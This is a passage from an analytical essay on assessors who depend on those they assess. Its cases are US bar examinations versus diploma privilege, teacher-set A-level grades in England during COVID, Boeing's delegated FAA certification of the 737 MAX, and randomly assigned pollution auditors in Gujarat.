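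CLEAR's *Research*, a note from an association of licensing bodies, summarises a study of experienced lawyers who move to a new state. Waiving the examination for them raised the number who took out new licences by 38%, and these additional lawyers were disciplined at higher rates. This favours the examination, but lawyers who already hold a licence and choose to move may differ from new graduates.

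### What discipline records miss

Most lawyer discipline has little to do with competence. Violations of the duty of competence made up 4% of cases in the Connecticut study and appeared in 12.9% of the Wisconsin decisions Markovic studied, usually alongside other violations. Lawyers are more often disciplined for neglecting clients, mishandling their money or charging improper fees.

A client whose lawyer overlooks a good argument may never find out. Markovic, citing Rozema, reports that authorities dismiss 87% of complaints before a hearing. Some states also issue private reprimands or send lawyers with addictions to treatment programmes, neither of which is a public sanction.

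Lawyers also drop out of the records. A bad lawyer who finds no clients and changes career after three years will not show up in discipline statistics at 25 years. One who moves may be disciplined in another state. Lawyers admitted through the diploma privilege may move less often than those who passed the bar examination, because some states make it harder for them. NCBE's *Oregon* (2026) lists them as ineligible for the state's examination-free route for experienced lawyers from elsewhere.

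Suppose 4% of lawyers in each of two groups receive a sanction for reasons unrelated to competence, and the authorities catch one incompetent lawyer in ten. If 10% of the examined group and 20% of the unexamined group are incompetent, the groups' sanction rates would be 5% and 6%. Incompetence is twice as common in the unexamined group, yet the sanction rates differ by only one percentage point, close to the gap Rozema measured. The same gap could appear if both groups were equally competent and only one had taken an ethics test.

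Researchers in Nevada used a more direct measure, ratings of lawyers' effectiveness at work. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reports that scores on the multiple-choice paper had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with those ratings, and that judges' ratings correlated modestly with scores on the written papers. But the ratings cover only people who passed, which weakens any correlation.

### Public protection or a barrier?

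Defenders of the bar examination care as much about who decides on admission as about discipline rates. In *In re Proposed Amendments Concerning the Bar Examination* (1980), the Montana Supreme Court objected that it had effectively left the choice of the state's lawyers to the ABA. The NCBE, which writes the examination and so has an interest in the outcome, made a similar argument in 2020, when it warned that diploma privilege left no independent final check on graduates. South Dakota's chief justice, Steven Jensen, opposed a proposal to admit graduates of the state's law school "without a separate assessment of their competence" (Above the Law, 2023).

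Critics reply that the examination is expensive and excludes some groups more than others. An Iowa bar committee put the cost of going from graduation to a licence at $29,000. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) reports that 84% of white candidates and 58% of Black candidates passed at their first attempt in 2023. In one older study of more than 23,000 graduates, about 95% eventually passed, but those who can't afford another attempt may give up. Washington State Bar News' *New Pathways to Practice* (2026) describes a candidate named Rea, who had a new baby to support and could not take months off to sit the examination again.

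Some states adopted the bar examination to exclude people. South Carolina abolished its diploma privilege in 1950, just before its new law school for Black students produced its first graduates. The examination could still protect clients, but these states did not adopt it because of evidence that unexamined lawyers had done harm.

If a state dropped the bar examination but kept the ethics test, misconduct among lawyers might not increase much, but the effect on their competence is unknown.

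### The emergency licences of 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Louisiana, Oregon, Utah, Washington and the District of Columbia let some graduates skip the examination. The Bar Examiner counts 1,489 people who got a licence this way in 2020 and 2021, 552 of them in Washington. Washington Lawyer (2020) reports that Utah accepted only graduates of schools where at least 86% passed on the first attempt, while Washington also accepted people who had already failed. Utah also required a period of supervised practice.

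It is too early to judge these lawyers by their discipline records. Most have practised for about six years, and Rozema found no clear difference between lawyers licensed with and without an examination even after ten. In his study, 1.7% of those licensed without one received a public sanction within ten years. At the same rate, about 25 of these lawyers would be sanctioned across five jurisdictions, too few to reveal a modest difference. Oregon and Washington also lowered their pass marks to 266 in 2020, so the graduates who sat the examination there are not an ideal comparison group.

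### Licences by portfolio

Since 2024, graduates in Oregon have had a permanent alternative to the bar examination, the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program* explains that candidates work for 675 hours under a licensed lawyer and submit a portfolio of legal work, which the state's bar examiners assess. The school says that four of the first five people licensed this way were its graduates, but five successes do not give a pass rate. In July 2025, 74.5% of 362 candidates passed the ordinary examination, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2025).

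Washington's bar association sent a similar plan to the state's supreme court in April 2026, and the court was still considering it in June. Candidates would work for 825 hours, about six months, and lead two client interviews and a negotiation. They would also submit six pieces of written work and pass an open-book test on Washington law. In May 2025, Nevada's supreme court approved a new licensing examination that includes supervised practice (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

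Under diploma privilege, a law school vouches for its own graduates. In Oregon, the state's examiners judge the portfolio, and Washington's would do the same. But Washington's examiners would not watch the interviews or the negotiation. The supervisor would score those on a standard form, and would usually also be paying the candidate. A supervisor who wants to keep a useful employee has a reason to score generously, and two supervisors may interpret the same form differently.

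Lawyers licensed with and without a bar examination can be given the same test of those skills. New Hampshire exempts graduates of a small practical programme, the Daniel Webster Scholars, from the bar examination. In a 2015 study cited by Washington State Bar News, the programme's students did better in standardised client interviews than lawyers admitted within the previous two years. The programme may attract stronger students, and it trains them for this kind of work, so the result does not show that a portfolio is better than an examination. But the study compared both groups on the same task, which is not possible with discipline records.

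## School grades set by teachers in England in 2020 and 2021

The Wisconsin comparison is difficult because examined and unexamined lawyers mostly went to different law schools. English schools offer a closer comparison because pupils at the same schools were graded by outside examiners in 2019 and 2022 and by the schools themselves in 2020 and 2021.

Pupils in England take GCSEs at 16. Many then take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects, and universities use the grades to choose applicants. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Four exam boards normally set and mark the papers, and a regulator, Ofqual, oversees the boards. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19, and in January 2021 it cancelled the 2021 summer exams too.

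### A-level results from 2019 to 2026

| Year | Who decided the grades | Share of A-level grades at A or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exam boards | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Schools, for most pupils | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Schools | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exam boards, grading more generously than in 2019 | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exam boards, grading close to the 2019 standard | 26.5% |

The share also rose over the same two years in Wales, from 27.0% to 48.3%, and in Northern Ireland, from 30.9% to 50.8%, according to Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021).

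Ofqual planned the fall in grades after 2021, so the fall is not a reliable measure of how generous teachers had been. Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023) describes a two-year plan to return grading to its pre-pandemic level, and the 2022 figure is close to halfway between those for 2019 and 2021. In 2023, the exam boards made allowances where national performance was weaker than before the pandemic, so that a pupil who would have earned a given grade in 2019 was just as likely to get it. Results would therefore have ended up near those of 2019 even if pupils had not fully caught up. This makes the 2019 results a much better benchmark for the teachers' grades than any later results.

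Since then the share has risen slightly, to 28.2% in 2025 and 28.3% in 2026. Ofqual's *A Level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) attributes most of the latest change to slightly stronger candidates in maths and reports that the standard of work for each grade stayed the same.

### What schools had to do

In 2020, schools had to predict the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in the exams. These predictions were called centre assessment grades. Two teachers of the subject, one of them the head of department or subject lead, signed off the grades, and the head of the school declared them accurate. Schools could compare their proposed grades with their own past results, but nobody standardised judgements across schools beforehand.

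In 2021, schools submitted teacher-assessed grades, based on how well pupils had performed on the material they had been taught. Teachers could use mock exams, class tests or coursework as evidence. According to Ofqual's *GCSE, AS and A level summer report 2021* (2021), the exam boards also supplied questions, mostly from past papers, with mark schemes and some data on how earlier candidates had done.

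The exam boards' questions could have served as common items, but teachers did not have to use them and could write their own tests. The boards also put the questions on public websites in April, so pupils could practise them before the test. Ofqual did not set a compulsory test because school closures had left pupils with different gaps in the syllabus. This was a fair objection to a full exam, but without a compulsory test there was no shared piece of work on which to compare one school's A with another's.

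### The statistical model of 2020

In 2020, Ofqual originally planned for exam boards to adjust the grades that schools had signed off, using a statistical model called the direct centre-level performance approach. For each subject at each school, the model adjusted earlier pupils' grades for differences in prior attainment (how well each year group had done in earlier exams) to produce a set of grades for the current year. The boards then assigned these grades according to the school's ranking of its pupils.

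Suppose a school proposes an A for 8 of its 20 chemistry pupils. In recent years a quarter of its chemistry pupils got an A, and this year's group had similar GCSE results. The model allows five As, which go to the top five pupils in the teachers' ranking, and the next three get a B. The school gets about as many As as it would have expected from an exam. But those three pupils lost their As because of how other people had done in earlier years, whereas in an exam they could have earned them by writing good answers. A school whose teaching had improved also had no way to prove it.

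In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual told schools to expect adjustments that would give the grades "the same currency" as those of other years. Over a third of the proposed A-level grades came down, and some pupils lost university places. Ofqual checked whether poorer pupils had lost more, and reported in *Annex Q* (2020) that adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall. Better-off pupils lost more at A and A*, while poorer pupils lost more at the lower grades.

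The model never won public confidence, and Ofqual abandoned it on 17 August 2020. Each pupil received the higher of the school's grade and the model's, which for most pupils was the school's. This rule removed every downward correction and kept the few upward ones, so the final results were slightly higher than the schools had proposed.

### The evidence checks of 2021

For 2021, Ofqual replaced the model with checks on schools' evidence. The exam boards' joint council, JCQ, set out three stages in its *External Quality Assurance process summary* (2021). First, the boards reviewed a policy from every school explaining how it would decide grades. They then held online visits with schools that seemed to need more help. After schools submitted their grades, the boards examined samples of pupils' work.

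Ofqual's *Summer 2021 results analysis and quality assurance* (2021) describes the last stage. The boards scrutinised work from 1,101 schools and colleges, about one in five. They chose some at random and others because their grades looked unusual or someone had raised concerns about malpractice. Subject experts, usually senior examiners, considered whether the work supported the grades, but did not re-mark it. They were satisfied straight away with the work from 85% of the schools and colleges.

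The exam boards could not change a grade themselves and could only ask the school to reconsider it. FE Week's *Just 195 of 5.7m teacher grades changed after exam board reviews* reports that 159 of the sampled schools faced further scrutiny. Of these, 133 kept their original grades and the other 26 changed 195 grades in total, about one in every 29,000 of the GCSE, AS and A-level grades that schools submitted that summer.

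If schools had awarded A and A* at the 2019 rate, they would have given about 144,000 fewer of these grades at A level alone. Both figures can be right, because the experts were checking whether a folder of work supported its grade, not whether results matched those of 2019. The school had chosen much of that work, set the conditions under which pupils did it, and often written the questions. A folder of good answers to easy questions could support an A. To find out whether the standard had changed, the boards would have had to re-mark the work and allow for how hard each task was, which is very difficult when every school has set different tasks.

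The schools' internal checks seem to have changed much more. In an Ofqual survey reported by FE Week (2022), nearly half the staff involved in those checks said grades had changed.

### Ofqual's evaluation of the 2020 grades

*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021), published by Ofqual, is the most thorough study of the 2020 grades. It compares the grades that schools proposed in 2020 with exam results from 2018 and 2019, linked to official records on the pupils. For A levels, the researchers included only 18-year-olds taking three subjects, to compare similar pupils in each year. This left about 420,000 grades for 2020, from 142,000 pupils at almost 2,500 schools and colleges.

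The researchers turned the grades into numbers, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*. They then fitted the same statistical models to each year's grades to estimate how grades varied with prior attainment, sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, local deprivation, school type and other characteristics, holding the rest constant. If teachers had favoured some group more than exams did, that group's estimate should have shifted in 2020. The researchers counted a shift as notable only if it was larger than both a tenth of a grade and the change between 2018 and 2019.

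The average A-level grade rose from 3.55 in 2019, midway between a C and a B, to 4.06, just above a B. The rise was 0.49 when measured against the average of the two earlier years, and GCSE grades also rose by about half a grade. Most of the other relationships hardly changed. Prior attainment was still by far the best predictor of grades, and all the pupil and school characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

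A few patterns in the grades changed. At A level, boys outperformed comparable girls by 0.22 grades in 2019 but by only 0.06 in 2020. Some teachers told Ofqual's interviewers that boys often work harder just before exams, but that teachers could not give credit for this without evidence. Groups with few pupils in a subject also gained more than larger ones, perhaps because teachers had less evidence from their past results.

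Private schools are an exception that is harder to explain. The odds that one of their pupils got at least an A were 1.29 times those of a comparable pupil at an ordinary state school in 2019, and 1.98 times in 2020. The model already allows for a general rise in grades, so equal generosity across all schools is unlikely to account for the increase. For 2021, Tes reports that private schools' share of A* grades rose by 12.1 percentage points and that exam boards were investigating allegations of malpractice. But the boards' experts found no type of school more likely than others to have submitted unsupported grades. Private schools also have many pupils near the top boundaries, so even a uniform rise would give them more top grades.

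Schools in England seem to have become more generous by broadly similar amounts, unlike UK medical schools, which set very different pass marks for the same questions. Stratton and colleagues found that results differed less between schools in 2020 than before. In A-level maths, Ofqual put the spread (standard deviation) of schools' year-on-year changes at 13.6 points in 2019 and about 11 in both 2020 and 2021.

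The stability of schools' results is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it seems. Some schools told interviewers that they had adjusted their 2020 grades to fit their own earlier results almost exactly, so their results would look stable whether or not their pupils deserved the grades. The close link between grades and prior attainment has the same problem, because schools used prior attainment as evidence when they decided the grades.

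### How a ranking can survive while the standard moves

A teacher might rank 100 pupils exactly as an examiner would, but give an A to the top 44 when the examiner would give it only to the top 25. Pupils with good GCSEs would still do better than pupils with poor ones, by about as much as before, and so would pupils at strong schools. A researcher who looked only at these relationships would find little wrong, although 19 pupils would have an A that the examiner would have refused.

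Something similar happened in Stratton and colleagues' main A-level model. The model's starting value is the grade it predicts for a pupil who has average prior attainment and belongs to a set of reference categories. This value was 3.89 in 2018 and 3.92 in 2019, then rose by almost half a grade to 4.37 in 2020. Most of the estimated differences between groups of pupils stayed about the same.

How much this matters depends on how people use the grades. A university choosing between applicants from the same year mainly needs the grades to rank them correctly. An employer comparing a 2019 candidate with a 2021 candidate needs the standard to be the same in both years, and so does a physics department that expects students with an A in maths to know a certain amount of calculus. If the pupils of 2021 were as able as those of 2019 and teachers ranked them correctly, about 43% of the grades at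 A or above in 2021 would have been Bs in 2019.

Raising everyone's grades also eventually makes them less useful for ranking pupils, because nobody can score higher than an A*. According to Ofqual, 1.6% of pupils who took three A levels got three A*s in 2019, 4.3% in 2020 and 6.9% in 2021. A medical school choosing among applicants with three A*s could no longer use their grades to distinguish the exceptional from the very good.

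Stratton and colleagues compared groups of pupils, so their results do not show that teachers ranked individual pupils correctly. If a teacher had swapped the grades of two girls with the same GCSE results at the same school, none of the estimates would have changed. The measured characteristics did not explain well over half of the variation in A-level grades, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this unexplained variation followed its usual pattern.

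### Why teachers gave higher grades

Many teachers gave pupils the benefit of the doubt. In the interviews that Stratton and colleagues cite, teachers explained that a class usually has several pupils who could reach a certain grade if all went well. In a normal year, some of them miss it because they panic, revise too little, or find that the questions don't suit them. The teachers could not know which pupils would miss it, so they gave that grade to all of them.

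Suppose ten pupils each have a 70% chance of an A in the exam, and another ten each have a 30% chance. About ten pupils will get an A, seven from the first group and three from the second. A teacher who follows the 2020 instructions and gives each pupil their most likely grade also awards ten As, all to the first group. A teacher who gives an A to everyone who could get one on a good day awards twenty. The instruction to give the most likely grade therefore did not make inflation inevitable. Grades rose because teachers resolved doubts in pupils' favour, which a kind and honest teacher might do without thinking of it as lowering a standard.

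Stratton and colleagues cite an analysis by Benton, who found that the 2020 grades were about as generous as one would expect if teachers knew how uncertain their judgements were and wanted no pupil to lose out. Studies of A-level grades that teachers predicted for university applications before the pandemic found that the predictions were about half a grade too high, and that 75% of applicants did worse in their best three A levels than predicted. Some schools used such predictions as evidence in 2020, when many pupils already had university offers that depended on their grades.

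Pressure on teachers probably played a part too, although not all of it pushed grades up. In the Ofqual survey, half of the 1,500 staff said they had felt undue pressure on their judgement in 2021, compared with 31% in 2020. The pressure came from parents, pupils and senior leaders, and FE Week reports that the leaders often wanted lower grades, to match the school's earlier results. League tables are a less convincing explanation because the government suspended them for both years, although schools could still advertise their results.

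The 2020 model may have encouraged teachers to grade generously. Teachers knew that the boards would adjust their grades, and Stratton and colleagues suggest that some may have seen no harm in aiming high, or may have wanted to protect their pupils from a cut. Others held back for fear of attracting attention. When Ofqual dropped the model, any grades that teachers had set high in expectation of a cut became final. The model can't be the main cause of generous grading in both years, because schools knew in 2021 that there would be no such model and grades rose further.

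Another explanation Ofqual offered for the 2021 grades was that the most able pupils had coped best with studying alone. That might explain why top grades rose more than lower ones, but not why more pupils earned an A after months of closed schools than after a normal year of teaching.

### Pupils who have a bad day in the exam

Exams also misgrade pupils. A pupil who has hay fever or revised the wrong topics may get a B after two years of A-grade work, and a teacher who has read all that work may be a better judge than an examiner with three papers. Prior attainment explained 38% of the variation in A-level grades in 2020, up from 32% in 2019. Stratton and colleagues point out that such a rise would be expected if teachers had removed some of the luck. It would also be expected if teachers had relied too much on old GCSE results and overlooked pupils who had since improved.

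But luck probably helped about as many pupils in the 2019 exams as it hurt. A teacher who removed only the luck would raise the grades of pupils who had a bad day and lower the grades of those who happened to have revised the right poem, so the average would stay about the same. The fallibility of exams is therefore a good reason to expect some individual grades to differ, but it is a poor explanation for an average rise of half a grade.

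To find out how often teachers or examiners were wrong about individuals, researchers would need teacher grades and exam grades for the same pupils, but the summer exams were cancelled. Pupils who were unhappy with their grades could take an exam in the autumn, but they were a self-selected group with extra months to revise, and those who thought their grade was too generous had no reason to take one.

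## Checkers who depend on the firm: Boeing's engineers and factory auditors in Gujarat

Teachers in England had no common task on which outsiders could compare their pupils' work. American aircraft makers and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did have to meet common standards set by governments, but the people who checked compliance were paid by the companies they checked.

### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

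The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issues several kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the work required for both.

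At Boeing, ordinary engineers test a system and write up the results. A separate unit of Boeing employees then decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether the evidence satisfies the rules. The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate, and supervises and audits the unit. Boeing employs and pays the unit's members, as the travel blog View from the Wing points out in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), so the FAA (2026) overstates the unit's independence when it calls it an independent group within the company. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

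### How MCAS changed before certification

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

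In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and activated only if sensors showed both a steep angle and a high g-force. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, and could trigger it again after the pilots had corrected the first movement.

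How much protection a system needs depends on how bad its failure would be. Under the FAA's rules, no single broken part may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing put an unwanted MCAS activation in a less serious category because it assumed, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would recognise and counter the movement within about four seconds. On that assumption, Boeing could rely on one sensor. But one sensor was not enough if pilots needed longer, because the same fault could then destroy the aircraft.

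Boeing had evidence against the assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Over three years later, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail. The simulator tests behind Boeing's safety assessment also left out the other alarms that a broken angle sensor triggers.

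### Three crews and one fault

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be on the flight deck, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The plane landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the cut-out switches in the maintenance log.

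The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began to give false readings after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

Of these three crews, only the one with an extra pilot regained control. Boeing had counted on two ordinary pilots to do it within seconds.

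### What the FAA knew

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (US Department of Transportation inspector general, 2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general blamed communication gaps and FAA guidance that dealt poorly with new technology in an old aircraft model.

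The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they had not known. Boeing had not sent to the FAA certification documents describing the change.

The House committee found that Boeing had also played down MCAS. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new could mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed. Some of these representatives knew about the 10-second simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA.

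This is the clearest sign that the checkers' position mattered. They had the facts the regulator lacked, and their job was to act for it. But replacing them with FAA employees would not have been enough, because those employees would have had to work from the same outdated documents. An independent assessor also needs to see the current design and the unfavourable test results.

### One failure with several causes

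Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the system was broken, because a compliant model had crashed twice in under five months. If the model did comply, the regulations were partly at fault, and an honest outsider who applied them might have approved it too.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's main factors, including production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and conflicts of interest among Boeing's representatives. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, also recorded doubts about the airlines. The Lion Air mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's 737 MAX simulator. The FAA later shut down the Florida workshop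 that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor.

Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there is no otherwise identical 737 MAX programme in which FAA employees made every decision. The case does show how dependence can do damage, because the committee identified particular facts that the FAA's representatives at Boeing learned but apparently didn't pass on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied also reported undue pressure. But we can't tell from one case how often such pressure leads to an unsafe approval.

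Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had also improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again, and they concerned the assumption about pilot reaction times that had already proved wrong.

AirlinerWatch (2023) reports that a further Department of Transportation review found the FAA still short of measurable data on human factors, meaning how people behave when they operate a machine. Without such data, the FAA has little to check a manufacturer's estimate against.

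### The case for delegation

Aviation became much safer while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. HSToday reports that even the inspector general's office, a persistent critic of the FAA, says the agency has historically had an excellent safety record. If letting manufacturers judge their own compliance were as dangerous as it sounds, more designs would probably have failed like the 737 MAX.

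The record shows that flying can be safe under delegation, but it can't show that delegation made flying safer, or even that it did no harm. Improvements in engines, pilot training and accident investigation could have hidden a modest harm. Fatal crashes are so rare that a weakness in certification could last for years before anyone noticed.

Expertise is a better argument for relying on Boeing's engineers. View from the Wing puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, against at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA could not repeat all of Boeing's analysis, and the people who understand a flight-control system best are usually those who built it. This is a strong reason for Boeing to run the tests, but a weaker one for its employees to judge the results, especially when those rest on a guess about pilots rather than on specialist knowledge of the aircraft.

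### The 2020 law

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must approve the individual members of units like Boeing's and assign its own safety advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and face penalties if they interfere with the unit's work. The FAA must also check any assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates compliance decisions on critical new design features.

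The last rule is aimed directly at what went wrong with MCAS. The law also gives the FAA a say in choosing the checkers, although Boeing still pays them.

Two months later, the inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the inspector general thought much work remained.

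### Boeing's powers in 2025 and 2026

The best-known penalty concerned a different certificate. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. Imposing this penalty earlier could not have prevented the MAX crashes, because inspectors compare a finished aircraft with the approved design, and MCAS was part of that design.

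FAA officials tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were rising, and that they based the 787 decision on three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the plan stalled.

In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. From late September, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA reported that the two groups had produced "comparable production quality findings", and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA still inspects the production line. Boeing's restored power does not include approving the designs of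 the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two further versions of the 737 MAX.

Comparing alternating weeks is sensible because the same factories were building the same models throughout. But Boeing's staff presumably knew whose week it was and that regaining their lost power depended on the outcome. The FAA's announcement also contains no figures.

Similar findings would be more reassuring if the FAA's inspectors were known to be good at spotting defects, because the findings will also match if Boeing and the FAA overlook the same faults. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, describes an inspector general's audit that found weaknesses in how the FAA identifies and resolves production problems at Boeing. A third group of inspectors could have re-examined a random sample of aircraft from both sets of weeks, without knowing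 who had approved them.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

Researchers made that kind of repeat check on pollution auditors in Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year experiment, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Unlike Boeing's unit, the auditors were third-party assessors in the everyday sense, but they still needed the plant's business.

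The system looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure.

A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. A plant that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for a proper audit, and an auditor who found violations could expect to lose the client.

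### What the researchers changed

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have differed only by chance at the start.

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
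- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat tests. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

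Near the end of the second year, the colleges also tested a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning that anyone might check them, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved.

### What the repeat tests found

Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. For suspended particles in chimney gas, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% exceeded it. In the repeat tests, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

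Honest audits could also produce clustering if plants cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. In either case, the repeat readings would have clustered too, and they did not. The repeat readings also included more very low values than the audits did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number instead of measuring.

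The new rules made the reports much more accurate:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat tests, all pollutants | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |

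The last row measures false passes. Auditors hired by the plants reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while the repeat tests supported only 56%. The new rules removed roughly four-fifths of that gap.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of rules and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at assigned plants than at plants that had hired the firm. Because this comparison is within the same firms, better auditors volunteering for the new scheme doesn't explain the stricter reports.

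### Did pollution fall?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. The average at those plants was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant at the average would still be well over the limit after such a fall.

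The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The fall in pollution came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants at more than 10 times the limit received a closure warning or lost their power supply in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 1.5 times over. Truthful audits were therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters.

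This result is less certain than the one on honesty. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The fall in water pollution was only marginally significant, and air pollution showed no clear change. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also bad. They put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

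### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new scheme contributed, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. For instance, if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would still get more work, whoever paid the fee.

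Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, although something else could have changed that year. Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the scheme paid only 21,000 more, so an auditor who cared only about money and expected no check would have kept the fee and invented the readings.

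The critical blog gulzar05 (2015) asks whether anyone needed a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the audited firm chooses and pays. The blogger notes that Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works, and considers the old system a poor baseline, but grants that the study helped to overcome resistance inside the regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants had all agreed beforehand that the old audits were unreliable, so the direction of the result was predictable. Its size was not predictable, and it was not obvious that the same audit firms would behave so differently or that any plants would clean up.

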